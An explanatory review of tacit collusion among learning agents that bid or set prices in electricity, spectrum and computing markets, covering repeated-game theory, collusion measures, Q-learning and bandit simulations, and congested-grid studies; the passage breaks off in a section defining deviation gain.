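# Tacit collusion among learning agents that allocate energy, bandwidth and computing capacity

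## What is tacit collusion over a shared resource?

Tacit collusion is behaviour that keeps rivals' joint profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication between them. Economists have long studied it in markets where a few firms compete repeatedly, such as petrol stations in the same town. It now matters for infrastructure too, because software there has begun to take over decisions from traders and engineers. A learning agent is a program that adjusts its bids, prices or quantities based on the rewards from its past choices. Several such agents, each pursuing its owner's profit, may settle on an outcome that raises all the owners' profits at someone else's expense.

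Electricity is the clearest example. In Australia's National Electricity Market, a generating company offers its output in ten price bands. The operator (the body that runs the grid and its allocation rules) accepts offers from cheapest to most expensive until they cover demand, and the last offer it needs sets the price for every seller in the region. The price is recalculated every five minutes, and companies can shift output between their bands until shortly before each calculation. These details come from *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*, staff research at the Australian Energy Market Commission, which writes the market's rules. Suppose four companies let learning agents make their offers. Over thousands of rounds, each agent may find that moving some output into a higher-priced band raises the price of everything else it sells, as long as the other three don't offer more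 cheap output to replace it. If all four hold back output this way, households and factories pay more, and the grid may run expensive plants while cheaper ones stand idle.

Radio spectrum has a similar structure. *Learning Market Competition in Shared Spectrum* (Zai and Berry, 2026) models wireless providers that share a band of frequencies. Each provider's agent picks a price or a number of customers to serve, and learns from the revenue that follows. With computing capacity, the agents can be buyers instead of sellers. If a cloud provider auctions spare machine time to a handful of agents every hour, the agents gain by all keeping their bids low, and the provider loses revenue. Research on learning agents is most advanced for electricity, newer for spectrum and sparse for computing.

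### Collusion, market power and scarcity

Explicit collusion is the cartel, in which competitors talk to or pay one another to suppress rivalry. *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly* (Green, Marshall and Marx, 2013) distinguishes starting a collusive arrangement from running it. Economists call the arrangement explicit if the firms communicated at either stage. If they talked only at the start, lawyers would probably call it a "tacit agreement". If they never talked, lawyers would call it "tacit coordination", which is what economists mean by tacit collusion. It is called collusion because prices and quantities may end up where a cartel would have put them. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report to the European Commission, notes that it need not be collusion in the legal sense.

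Market power is the ability of one participant, acting alone, to move the price in its favour. A power station behind a congested line may have a lot of it, because no other plant can reach the customers on its side. Scarcity can raise prices without anyone acting strategically. When demand exceeds capacity, the price rises until some buyers drop out. Tacit collusion, market power and scarcity can all produce prices that look supra-competitive, meaning above the level that a stated competitive benchmark predicts, so an observer could easily confuse them.

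### Two suppliers who meet repeatedly

Two suppliers with no costs sell into a market where the price is 1 − X, X being their total supply. Each chooses how much to supply, which makes this quantity competition, or Cournot competition in the textbooks. (In price competition, or Bertrand competition, firms choose prices and customers decide how much to buy from whom.)

If the rival supplies y, a supplier that supplies x earns x(1 − y − x), which is largest when x = (1 − y)/2. Both suppliers maximize their earnings, given what the other supplies, when each supplies 1/3. The price is then 1/3 and each earns 1/9. This is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant can gain by changing its own choice alone.

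The two suppliers could earn more by acting together. Their joint revenue, X(1 − X), peaks at X = 1/2, where each would supply 1/4, sell at a price of 1/2 and earn 1/8, which is 1/72 more than in the Nash equilibrium. Buyers' surplus, the value they get minus what they pay, is X²/2. It would fall by 7/72, while the two suppliers together would gain only 2/72. The difference of 5/72 is what the lost output would have been worth to buyers beyond its production cost.

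However, an agent can gain in a single round by breaking the collusion. If its rival keeps supplying 1/4, the agent's best reply is (1 − 1/4)/2 = 3/8, which earns 9/64 for that round.

| Situation | Supply | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1/3 each | 1/3 | 1/9 each (0.111) |
| Collusion | 1/4 each | 1/2 | 1/8 each (0.125) |
| One supplier deviates | 3/8 against 1/4 | 3/8 | 9/64 against 3/32 (0.141 against 0.094) |

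If the suppliers met only once, each would deviate and collusion would fall apart. Repetition changes the sum, because a supplier that deviates today can lose tomorrow's collusive profits. How much tomorrow counts depends on the discount factor δ, the weight a supplier puts on one unit of profit in the next round compared with one unit now. Suppose any deviation ends collusion for good, and both suppliers return to the Nash equilibrium forever. The deviator gains 9/64 − 1/8 = 1/64 once. It then loses 1/72 in every later round, and the discounted total of those losses is (1/72) × δ/(1 − δ). Collusion holds if the loss is at least as large as the gain:

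(1/72) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1/64, so δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 9/8, so δ ≥ 9/17, or about 0.53.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.15/6.207 Networks Problem Set #9* (2022) sets this result as an exercise. The threshold of 9/17 is easy to meet. A discount factor δ corresponds to an interest rate R through δ = 1/(1 + R), so 9/17 means an interest rate of about 89 percent per round, and a round on a power grid may last five minutes. A learning agent's programmer chooses its discount factor. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), the best-known simulation of price-setting agents, used 0.95.

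Ending collusion forever is also a rather crude punishment. Under a reward-punishment scheme, rivals respond to a deviation by competing harder for a while, then return to the profitable outcome. *Application*, an MIT OpenCourseWare course chapter on implicit cartels, works through a version with a single round of punishment. After a deviation, both suppliers supply one full unit each, the price drops to zero, and they resume colluding in the next round. Neither can gain by supplying less during the punishment, since the other's unit alone keeps the price at zero. With two costless suppliers, this sustains full collusion at any discount factor of 1/8 or more.

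These calculations show only that collusion can last once it exists. Playing the Nash equilibrium in every round is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and so are many arrangements in between. The general result, known as the folk theorem, is that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of payoffs (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*). Green and colleagues point out that the theorem does not explain how rivals would reach one of the profitable arrangements. Human managers might need to talk to each other. Researchers have mostly had to use simulations to find out whether learning agents can get there by trial and error.

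The example also shows why a high price is weak evidence of collusion. Many small suppliers with no costs would push the price towards zero, so the Nash price of 1/3 already includes a margin that comes entirely from market power, without coordination. Now suppose each supplier can produce at most 1/4. Each would like to sell 3/8 but can sell only 1/4, and the price is 1/2. These are the same quantities and price as under collusion, but here they result from scarcity. An observer who did not know the plants' capacity could not tell the two cases apart from prices and quantities. For this reason, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, do not treat high profits alone as proof of tacit collusion.

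In work on prices, Calvano and colleagues similarly reserve the word "collusion" for cases sustained by a reward-punishment scheme. A collusive-looking outcome can also arise from how the algorithms learn, without any punishment, and this is called naive collusion. Buyers pay the same in both cases, but the remedy may well differ. Hiding rivals' past bids from an agent could prevent it from punishing them, but would do little to change an outcome that didn't depend on punishment.

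### Measuring how far collusion goes

Researchers need a scale that works across markets of different sizes. The usual one is the collusion index:

collusion index = (profit − Nash profit) / (collusive profit − Nash profit).

This ratio is 0 at the Nash equilibrium and 1 at full collusion. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) uses this name for it. Calvano and colleagues call it the average profit gain and report values between 0.70 and 0.90 for their agents.

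Suppose the two suppliers settle on 0.3 each. The price is 0.4, each earns 0.12, and the index is (0.12 − 1/9) / (1/8 − 1/9) = 0.64. Their output has moved only 40 percent of the way from the Nash level to the collusive one, and buyers have suffered only about 43 percent of the loss that full collusion would cause. The index is higher than both figures because profit changes slowly near its peak, so the first steps towards collusion bring most of the extra profit.

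A small positive index can arise without collusion, because simulated agents often choose from a short list of prices that may not include the exact Nash price. In Calvano and colleagues' set-up, rounding the Nash price up to the next price on the list would alone give an index of about 0.12.

The zero point of a collusion index can be ambiguous as well. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Markets with Congestion* (Zai and Berry, 2026), two firms choose among the prices 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Both charging 0.05 is a Nash equilibrium, but so is both charging 0.15, because a firm that undercuts from there wins every customer and still earns less. A price of 0.15 would therefore count as collusion if the index's zero were set at 0.05, but not if it were set at 0.15. Zai and Berry treat settling on the better equilibrium as a mild form of coordination, and reserve the term "tacit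 collusion" for prices above any Nash equilibrium of the single-round game.

### Why infrastructure is susceptible

The most obvious factor is the number of suppliers. With three suppliers in the example above, the discount factor needed for collusion rises from 9/17 to 4/7, and with ten it reaches about 0.75. This is because each supplier has a smaller share of the collusive profit to lose and more to gain by deviating. New entrants also undermine collusion, but infrastructure tends to keep them out. The ten largest companies accounted for nearly 80 percent of Australian generation in 2023, according to AEMC, and a new plant can take more than three years to go from plan to operation. Congested lines can also temporarily cut a region off, leaving it with only a few sellers.

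Frequent rounds help collusion because punishment follows quickly. If the two suppliers in the example met only every twelfth period, they would need a discount factor of about 0.95 per period instead of 0.53. Buyers have discouraged collusion by purchasing less often. Ivaldi and colleagues cite the US government's bulk purchases of vaccines, which made each contest larger and the next one further away.

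Published data let rivals see who deviated. A firm that sees only its own sales cannot tell whether a rival cheated or demand fell, so it must either overlook some cheating or start price wars when no one has cheated. Data help colluders more when they are prompt and cover individual firms rather than totals. Electricity markets vary in how much they reveal to participants. Australian generators get much current and forecast information from the operator, whereas the simulated agents of Seredyński and Tsaousoglou see the price at every point of the grid and their own results, but none of their rivals' bids.

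Most lists of risk factors rightly include inelastic demand (buyers hardly cut back when the price rises), because it makes collusion more profitable and worse for buyers. In the basic price-competition model of Ivaldi and colleagues, however, it does not make collusion more stable. The shape of demand scales the gain from deviating and the loss from punishment equally, so it has no effect on the discount factor that collusion requires.

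Capacity limits can make collusion easier or harder to sustain. A supplier near its limit has little to gain by undercutting, because it could not serve the extra customers, but it also has little spare capacity to punish a rival that undercuts. Unequal capacities more clearly make collusion harder. In a two-firm case that Ivaldi and colleagues work out, giving one firm twice the capacity of the other raises the discount factor required for collusion from 1/2 to 2/3.

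Some features of power grids work against collusion. Plants differ widely in cost and size, and collusion is easier when they are similar. Demand also rises and falls on a daily cycle. Ivaldi and colleagues find predictable cycles more disruptive than random swings, because deviating at the peak earns the most, just when the future profits it puts at risk are about to shrink. But rounds are only minutes apart, so impatience is unlikely to prevent collusion. Finding a profitable arrangement and noticing when someone deviates from it seem to be harder problems.

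### When using less helps everyone

Shared infrastructure differs from the petrol stations because it can become congested. The arithmetic for the two suppliers also describes two users of one communication link, where 1 − X is the value of a unit of traffic to its sender once X units in total have slowed the link down. If each user acts independently, it sends 1/3 and gets 1/9. If both hold back to 1/4, each gets 1/8, and there are no buyers to lose from it. The restraint that cost buyers 7/72 in the supplier example is good management of a crowded link here, and an operator that trained it out of the agents would leave both users worse off.

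Collusion over shared spectrum can reduce congestion, but it also raises prices. In Zai and Berry's model, customers face a provider's price plus a penalty for congestion, and they switch providers until that sum is the same at every provider that has customers. A very low price attracts customers who slow the service for everyone else without being charged for it. A collusive price keeps some of them away, so total welfare, which includes both the providers' revenue and the customers' benefit, can be higher than under competition. The extra revenue goes to the providers, however, and customers may still be worse off.

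## How can agents learn to collude without being told to?

Most simulations of learning agents in markets use Q-learning, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989 for a single decision-maker in a fixed environment. It is slow and rather crude, but an agent using it can learn what price to charge and how to respond to a rival's last move.

### How Q-learning works

The agent keeps a table. Each row stands for a state, meaning a situation the agent can observe, and each column for an action it can take. The number in a cell, Q(s, a), is the agent's current estimate of the total discounted profit it will earn if it takes action a in state s and chooses well afterwards. The starting numbers are arbitrary. After each round the agent updates one cell, the one for the state it was in and the action it took:

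new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q in the next state].

The learning rate α is the weight on the new observation, and δ is the discount factor. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the cell holds 6.00. The agent earns 0.30 this round, and the best cell in the next state's row holds 6.20. The bracket comes to 0.30 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.19, and the cell moves to 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × 6.19 = 6.03. All the other cells stay as they were, so learning is slow, and a wrong estimate can persist indefinitely if the agent never tries the action again.

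An agent needs to explore, because if it always picked the action with the highest estimated value, it would never find out whether actions that looked bad early on were better than they seemed. Under the common "ε-greedy" rule, it picks an action at random with probability ε and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. Programmers often reduce ε over time, so that the agent explores a lot at first and hardly at all later.

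Memory determines what the rows stand for. An agent with no memory has a single row, and can learn only that one price earns more than another on average. If the state is the previous round's prices, one row stands for "we both charged a high price" and another for "my rival undercut me", so the agent can learn to price differently in each state, as a reward-punishment scheme requires. Such a scheme also requires a discount factor (δ) above zero, because with δ = 0 the update ignores the next state.

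Mathematicians have shown that, under certain conditions, Q-learning finds the best policy for a single agent in an unchanging environment. That guarantee no longer holds when two agents learn against each other, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing.

### The experiment that started the debate

Calvano and colleagues had Q-learning agents set prices for two firms selling similar but not identical products. Each agent could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the Nash price to slightly above the price that would maximize joint profit. It remembered both firms' prices from the previous round, so its Q-table had 15 × 15 = 225 states and 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells. A session ended when neither agent's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 rounds, and the team ran 1,000 sessions for each setting.

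In the setting examined most closely, the collusion index averaged 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Cutting the discount factor to 0.35, which makes collusion harder to sustain in theory, lowered the index to 0.16, not far above the 0.12 that rounding to the price list can produce. Agents without memory also earned little more than rounding can explain. The agents priced almost competitively when collusion could not be an equilibrium, which suggests that their high prices elsewhere were not just the result of poor learning.

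The most influential part of the study was a forced-deviation test. Once the agents had settled, the researchers made one of them charge the price that would earn the most against its rival's current price for a single round, then let both follow their learned strategies again. The rival cut its price in the next round, and both prices returned to their old level, usually within five to seven rounds. In one example, the rival cut its price from 1.78 to about 1.54, still above the Nash price of about 1.47. Deviating reduced the agent's discounted profit in more than 95 percent of cases, typically by 3 to 4 percent. When the forced cut was small, both agents cut their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argued that these further cuts make sense as punishment but would be hard to explain if prices were just drifting back to a resting point.

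Learning took about 850,000 rounds on average with mid-range settings. With five-minute rounds, as in Australia's electricity market, that would be about eight years. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a newer method, soft actor-critic, in the same simulated market. It uses neural networks to generalize from each observation to nearby prices. These agents could reach collusive outcomes within 50,000 rounds, or just under six months at five minutes each. Their collusion was weaker and less reliable, with an average index of about 0.3. In 36 percent of Frick's tests, a one-round deviation was unprofitable. That figure is weak evidence of punishment on its own, because it was about 41 percent after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the Nash level.

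### Collusion without punishment

An older result had already suggested that punishment might not be necessary. In 2008 Waltman and Kaymak simulated Q-learning agents in quantity competition and found that they produced less than the Nash level. Output was even lower when the agents had no memory and no regard for the future, and so could not have been punishing anyone. Calvano and colleagues suspected that output was low because the agents had failed to learn.

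In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) show that this kind of failure can be systematic. Their agents are bandit algorithms, which choose repeatedly among a few actions and track the average reward from each. Because the agents never see a rival's price or profit, and nothing in their code refers to a rival, any collusion between them is naive collusion.

The agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a high price H and a low price L. Each earns β if both choose H and γ if both choose L. If their prices differ, the agent with the low price earns 1 and the other earns 0. The payoffs satisfy 1 > β > γ > 0, so L is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the only Nash equilibrium of a single round is for both to choose L. The example below uses β = 0.7 and γ = 0.3.

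Suppose both agents use an upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm. It scores each action by its average reward so far plus a bonus of c/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action and c is a constant. The agent tries untested actions first, then picks the action with the higher score. The bonus makes it return occasionally to actions it has neglected, but it never chooses at random. With c = 1 and ties going to H, the first six rounds are as follows.

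| Round | Score of H | Score of L | Both choose | Each earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | untested | untested | H | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.70 | untested | L | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.70 | 1.30 | H | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.30 | H | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 1.30 | L | 0.3 |
| 6 | 1.28 | 1.01 | H | 0.7 |

The agents run the same code and have received the same rewards, so they make the same choice every time. In their experience, H always earns 0.7 and L always earns 0.3. Neither ever undercuts the other and earns the payoff of 1 that makes L the better choice. They try L again in round 14 and then at longer and longer intervals, but always together. After the seventh try, L's score is 0.68, below the average reward from H, and neither agent chooses L again.

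Douglas and colleagues prove that two identical deterministic bandits always end up preferring H, for any β and γ that satisfy the inequality. The same happens with UCB agents that break ties at random, as long as the exploration bonus isn't too small.

Persistent randomness has the opposite effect. Suppose each agent picks at random in a tenth of rounds, indefinitely. Even when both favour H, each plays L in one round out of twenty, nearly always while the other is playing H. L earns 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.965 on average, against 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 for H, so the agents learn that L earns more. Douglas and colleagues prove that ε-greedy bandits with a fixed ε never learn to collude in the long run. They extend the proof to other bandits that keep exploring, provided both agents' choice probabilities converge.

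Both results follow from one inequality. Let h be the share of an agent's H rounds in which the rival also played H, and l the share of its L rounds in which the rival also played L. H looks better to the agent when

βh + (1 − γ)l > 1.

When the two agents act in lockstep, h and l are both 1, so the left side is β + 1 − γ, which exceeds 1 because β is larger than γ. If they choose independently, h and l add up to 1, so the left side is a weighted average of β and 1 − γ. Both are below 1, so the average is too.

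When exploration fades, the outcome is less predictable. One simple algorithm picks at random for a set number of rounds and then commits to whatever did best. With a single random round, two such agents collude a quarter of the time, and the probability falls exponentially as the random phase gets longer. But extra exploration does not reliably prevent collusion. If ε shrinks slowly instead, agents tend to collude when γ is less than about a quarter of β. In the example game, γ/β is 0.43, so these agents would usually compete, although identical UCB agents always collude in it. The same pair of algorithms can collude in one run and compete in the next. This may explain why memoryless agents priced almost competitively in Calvano's experiment and colluded in other simulations.

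Perfect lockstep is unlikely outside a simulation, but collusion was still common without it. When Douglas and colleagues gave the two UCB agents different exploration settings, 41.3 percent of 73,000 games ended in collusion. When one agent started up to 99 rounds late, 37.7 percent did. Small changes in the payoffs could affect whether the agents colluded. Douglas and colleagues also simulated a market with 100 prices, where identical UCB agents settled on the highest one, but random noise in demand scattered their prices.

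### Locking in a high price

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove something similar for Q-learning agents that do remember the last round's prices. Their agents experiment until a deadline and from then on always pick the highest cell. Take some high price, and let π be each firm's profit when all of them charge it. The firms charge that price in every round after the deadline if two conditions hold in each firm's table:

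- The high price has the highest value in two rows, the one for the last prices before the deadline and the one for "everyone charged the high price".
- In the "everyone charged the high price" row, no other price has a value above π/(1 − δ), which is what the high price earns if everyone charges it forever.

The first condition makes every firm choose the high price at the deadline. After that, each firm keeps updating the same cell, whose value moves towards π/(1 − δ). The second condition ensures that no other cell in the row ends up with a higher value. The cells for undercutting never change again. Undercutting might well be profitable, but the agent would not learn this unless it also updated the cells for actions it had not taken.

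Chica and colleagues also show that agents can reach these conditions from tables that start out full of zeros. They calculate a minimum probability from a single path, on which every firm happens to pick the high price in every experimental round. For two firms and 15 prices, this minimum is at most 1 in 50,625. The actual probability could be much higher, because many other paths may lead to the same conditions, but they don't estimate it. The theorem also holds for the Nash price, as long as firms make some profit at that price. It is therefore much better at explaining why prices stay high once exploration ends than how often they become high.

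Lock-in doesn't rule out punishment. The agents' tables might prescribe a return to the Nash price after any deviation, which would be a collusive equilibrium if the firms are patient enough. They might instead prescribe the high price whatever the rival does, which a rival could exploit. Prices are the same in both cases because no agent deviates.

### Did the agents in the 2020 experiment really punish?

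Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents in the same simulated market and found the original pattern. After a forced price cut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and the one-round deviation was unprofitable in 92 percent. But when they forced one agent to raise its price to the fully collusive level, the rival also cut its price in 960 pairs, and prices then returned in the same way. In 914 pairs, prices went back to the same point or cycle from all 225 states. Calvano and colleagues had seen this too, and took it to mean that their agents had learned to restart cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the system simply returns to rest after any disturbance.

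The reaction to price rises is inconclusive, because a strategy that punishes every departure, including upward ones, can be an equilibrium. The best possible deviation is more informative. When one agent's table was frozen, the most profitable strategy against it earned on average 17.5 percent more than the partner's learned strategy, and in only one pair were both agents already doing as well as they could. A firm usually gains if it plans several moves ahead, although it loses money if it undercuts once and then returns to its old strategy.

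This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who found that about half their sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium and that agents lost only 0.2 percent on average by not optimizing. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the earlier check covered only single-step changes from the usual path. They also stopped training after two million rounds, whether or not the agents had settled. When they retrained five pairs under the earlier study's stopping rule, the average gain from the best deviation was 10.4 percent. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with their main finding. The learned response probably discourages the simplest kind of undercutting, but it would not discourage an owner with a better algorithm. This kind of collusion might therefore not last long after one firm upgrades its software.

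### How easily does it break down?

More exploration can prevent collusion. Bichler and colleagues cite work by Abada and co-authors in which Q-learning agents with enough ε-greedy exploration did not collude, which fits the bandit results. But a firm may not want to explore that much, because random choices keep adding to an agent's regret. Regret is how much more the agent could have earned with a different rule for choosing, given what its rivals did. Algorithms that explore less over time can do better in a stable market, and these are the ones that sometimes or always collude.

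Collusion also tends to break down when agents leave the environment they trained in. Eschenbaum and colleagues paired agents that had trained separately, switched off learning, and found prices close to the Nash level. They attribute this to overfitting, meaning that each agent's strategy had become too specific to its training partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same at larger scale, with an index based on prices falling from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had earlier paired separately trained agents with learning left on. The index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

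Collusion is unlikely between agents that train separately and then stop learning, but much more plausible if they keep learning in the market. Collusion took tens of thousands of rounds to recover, which would be months in a five-minute electricity market. However, Eschenbaum and colleagues found that even after agents stopped learning, collusion survived the move to some new markets if each agent responded only to its own last price, apparently because these simpler strategies were less tied to one partner. Firms could exploit this by agreeing on how to design their algorithms, without discussing prices.

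The evidence is less clear when agents can choose among many prices, as they can in most real markets. With training fixed at two million rounds, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso saw their price-based index fall from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100. Calvano and colleagues still got 0.70 with 100 prices, but they measured profits and let the agents train until their behavior settled. More prices mean a bigger table and, in a fixed number of rounds, less experience per cell, so the gap may come largely from the amount of training.

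### Different tests and remedies

The forced-deviation test checks whether agents respond to undercutting. Bandits that can't observe their rivals have no such response, so they would pass the test while charging the same high price. A better test would measure how much a firm could gain from the best deviation against its rivals' actual strategies. If the gain is large, the firm has missed an opportunity and the collusion is at least partly naive. If there is no gain, the rivals' responses may be holding the price up. An investigator would need access to the algorithms to run this test, since market data record only the prices that firms chose.

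Some proposed remedies assume that collusion depends on punishment. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) aims to detect and dismantle the punishments that agents have learned, on the grounds that colluding Q-learning agents implicitly run a punishment scheme. Its evidence is Calvano's experiment, whose interpretation is now disputed. The approach would not address naive collusion.

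Changing when agents act is more likely to prevent naive collusion. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) simulated two Q-learning firms that updated prices at random times, and varied how often the updates coincided. Memoryless agents stopped colluding when their updates rarely coincided, because they could no longer move to high prices together. Agents that saw only a rival's average price since their own last update needed frequent joint updates to collude. Agents that saw the rival's current price colluded almost regardless of timing, so the results suggest restricting their information instead. Electricity markets that recalculate the price for everyone every five minutes put all bidders on the same schedule, which made collusion more likely in these simulations.

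## Do learning generators collude on a congested power grid?

The agents in the pricing experiments all sold to one pool of customers. Generators on a power grid sell to customers in many places, connected by lines that can carry only a limited amount of power. A full line can raise the price in one town and leave it unchanged in the next, even if nobody colludes, so it is harder to tell whether high prices come from collusion.

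### How the market sets local prices

Each generator offers amounts of electricity at prices it chooses. The operator then looks for the cheapest combination of offers that meets demand everywhere without overloading a line. This combination is called the dispatch. The price at each location is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there.

Penn State's *Locational Marginal Pricing*, a course page, works through an example with two locations. At the first, demand is 100 megawatt-hours and a generator produces power for $20 per megawatt-hour. At the second, demand is 800 megawatt-hours and a generator produces power for $40. Each generator could produce 1,000 megawatt-hours, and both offer their output at cost. If the line between the locations had no limit, the cheaper generator would supply all 900 megawatt-hours and the price would be $20 everywhere. If the line can carry only 500,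 the cheaper generator supplies 600 and the more expensive one supplies the other 300. One more megawatt-hour would then cost $20 at the first location and $40 at the second, so these are the two prices. Customers pay $34,000 in total and the generators receive $24,000. The operator keeps the $10,000 difference, known as congestion revenue, which comes from buying 500 megawatt-hours at $20 and selling them at $40.

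The full line also gives the expensive generator market power. Suppose it asks for $100 instead of $40. Nobody else can deliver the last 300 megawatt-hours, so the price at the second location rises to $100. The generator's profit goes from zero to $18,000. Customers pay $48,000 more, and the remaining $30,000 goes to the operator as congestion revenue. If demand doesn't respond to the price, only a price cap limits what the generator can ask. It can do this without its rival's help, so the high price is not collusion. Without the line limit, it would sell nothing at $100 unless the cheap generator asked for at least as much.

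Most real grids have loops. Power divides among parallel paths according to physical laws, so the operator can't choose to send it along the emptiest one. A single full line can therefore change prices at locations it doesn't touch, and it may be hard to tell which generators have market power.

### Comparing profits with every Nash equilibrium

One way to separate collusion from market power is to calculate what generators could earn without coordinating. *Analysis of Collusion and Competition in Electricity Markets Using an Agent-Based Approach* (Esmaeili Aliabadi, 2016) calls an outcome strongly collusive if every generator earns more than it would in any Nash equilibrium of a single round. In one example on a five-location grid, two generators with costs of $20 each can ask for $20, $30, $40 or $50, while a third always asks for $40.

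| Situation | Prices asked | First generator's profit | Second generator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | $20 and $30 | $3,429 | $786 |
| Collusion | $30 and $40 | $6,000 | $1,571 |
| Second generator deviates | $30 and $20 | $417 | $2,500 |

The first generator couldn't gain by deviating from the collusive outcome. The second would gain $929 once, then lose $786 in every later round if both returned to the Nash equilibrium for good. Collusion therefore holds at discount factors of about 0.54 or more, almost the same threshold as for the two suppliers in the first section. Unlike those suppliers, these generators produce exactly as much when they collude as in the Nash equilibrium, so an operator couldn't detect the collusion by monitoring only their output.

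The comparison has to cover every Nash equilibrium, because generators earn much more in some than in others. Another of Esmaeili Aliabadi's examples has three generators and four equilibria. In two of the equilibria, the generators earn $1,390, $3,740 and nothing. In the other two, they earn $2,085, $5,610 and $55. A researcher who had found only the first two might mistake the others for collusion, although no generator could gain by changing its strategy alone. In the collusive outcome, the generators earn $4,170, $11,220 and $220.

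Esmaeili Aliabadi and Chan applied this definition to learning agents in 2022. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou object that it is practical only in simple markets. The three-generator example has 245 combinations of bids, which a computer can check one by one. Four generators with 100 possible bids each have 100 million combinations, and checking each one requires solving the operator's dispatch problem. The definition also needs an equilibrium in which each generator sticks to a single bid, and none remains when Esmaeili Aliabadi adds one line to the three-generator grid. He concludes that there is no collusion in that case, but the definition could not have detected any.

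### Four generators in 18 environments

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou instead examine how agents behave after they have learned to bid. They simulate a grid with seven locations, adapted from the 2022 study's small test case, in which strong collusion was known to be possible.

Four generators, G1, G2, G5 and G6, can produce 157 megawatts between them. Total demand is 66, 85 or 96 megawatts, depending on the environment, and does not respond to price. Any three of the generators could meet even the highest demand, so none is indispensable unless a line is full. G1 and G2 always have costs of €20 per megawatt-hour. G5 and G6 have costs of €20 each, €30 and €10, or €40 and €1. The researchers ran each combination of demand level and costs with and without line limits, for a total of 18 environments.

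Each generator divides its capacity into 12 equal blocks and asks a separate price for each block. Its agent chooses only one number, a slope β between 0 and 4,000, which determines all 12 prices:

price of a block = true cost + β × (position of the block's midpoint, as a share of capacity).

A generator with costs of €20 and a slope of 60 would offer its first block at €22.50 and its last at €77.50. With a slope of zero, it would offer every block at its cost of €20.

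Each agent chooses its slope using its memory of local prices and its own recent bids and results. Training lasted 100,000 rounds per environment, or just under a year if rounds were five minutes apart. The agents bid at random for the first 4,000 rounds, then followed their learned strategies with some random variation, which faded out by round 90,000. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou judged the outcome by the last 10,000 rounds. The discount factor was 0.99, so the agents weighted future profits heavily.

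### Partly joint training

The agents bid separately but did not learn entirely independently. Their algorithm, multi-agent TD3, uses two kinds of neural network. An actor chooses an agent's bids using only that agent's history. A critic, which can use information about the whole market, estimates how much profit a bid will eventually bring, and the actor adjusts its bids to get higher estimates. After training, the actors bid without the critics. The agents do not communicate when they bid, and each is rewarded only for its own profit.

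Joint information makes learning more stable. If an agent's profit falls, the cause may be its own bid or a change in a rival's bid, and a critic with access to both bids can better distinguish these causes. *Learning Stability of Replay-Based Co-Optimization for Transmission Expansion under Strategic Bidding* (2026) describes a closely related method, in which a central critic evaluates all the generators' bids together. This kind of training does not necessarily lead to collusion. *A Reinforcement Learning-based Transmission Expansion Framework Considering Strategic Bidding in Electricity Markets* (2026) uses it on a congested grid and describes the resulting bids as "Nash-like".

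Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling of Collusion Behavior in the Electrical Market*, trained two agents separately rather than centrally, because real competitors would be unlikely to share their bids with a common critic. The agents bid on a three-location grid with a limited line. When the researchers rewarded each agent for its own profit, the agents bid $22.59 and $24.83, close to the Nash equilibrium that a different algorithm found. When rewarded for their joint profit, they learned to bid much higher, at $28.81 and $29.14.

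Liu, Chen and colleagues trained their agents separately and found no collusion, but this doesn't show that joint training caused the collusion on the seven-location grid. They set the discount factor to zero, so their agents had no reason to give up profit now to earn more in later rounds. A fairer comparison would be to retrain the four generators with a separate critic for each and change nothing else.

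### Which environments looked suspicious?

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou first calculated the price markup in each environment:

price markup = (average price − competitive price) / competitive price.

The competitive price here is the price if every generator offered its output at cost. Without line limits, it is €20 in all nine environments, so an average price of €30 would be a markup of 50 percent. Because the markup is measured from cost rather than from the Nash equilibrium, both market power and collusion raise it.

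Without line limits, markups were modest and showed no clear pattern. With line limits, they were much higher, especially when demand was high and the generators' costs were similar. Demand and generating capacity were the same in both versions, so the extra markup must come from the limits themselves or from how the agents responded to them, but this comparison can't separate the two.

The researchers therefore also measured the deviation gain, which is how much an agent could add to its profit in a single round by choosing the best possible bid against its rivals' learned bids:

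deviation gain = (profit from the best bid − profit from the learned bid) / profit from the learned bid.

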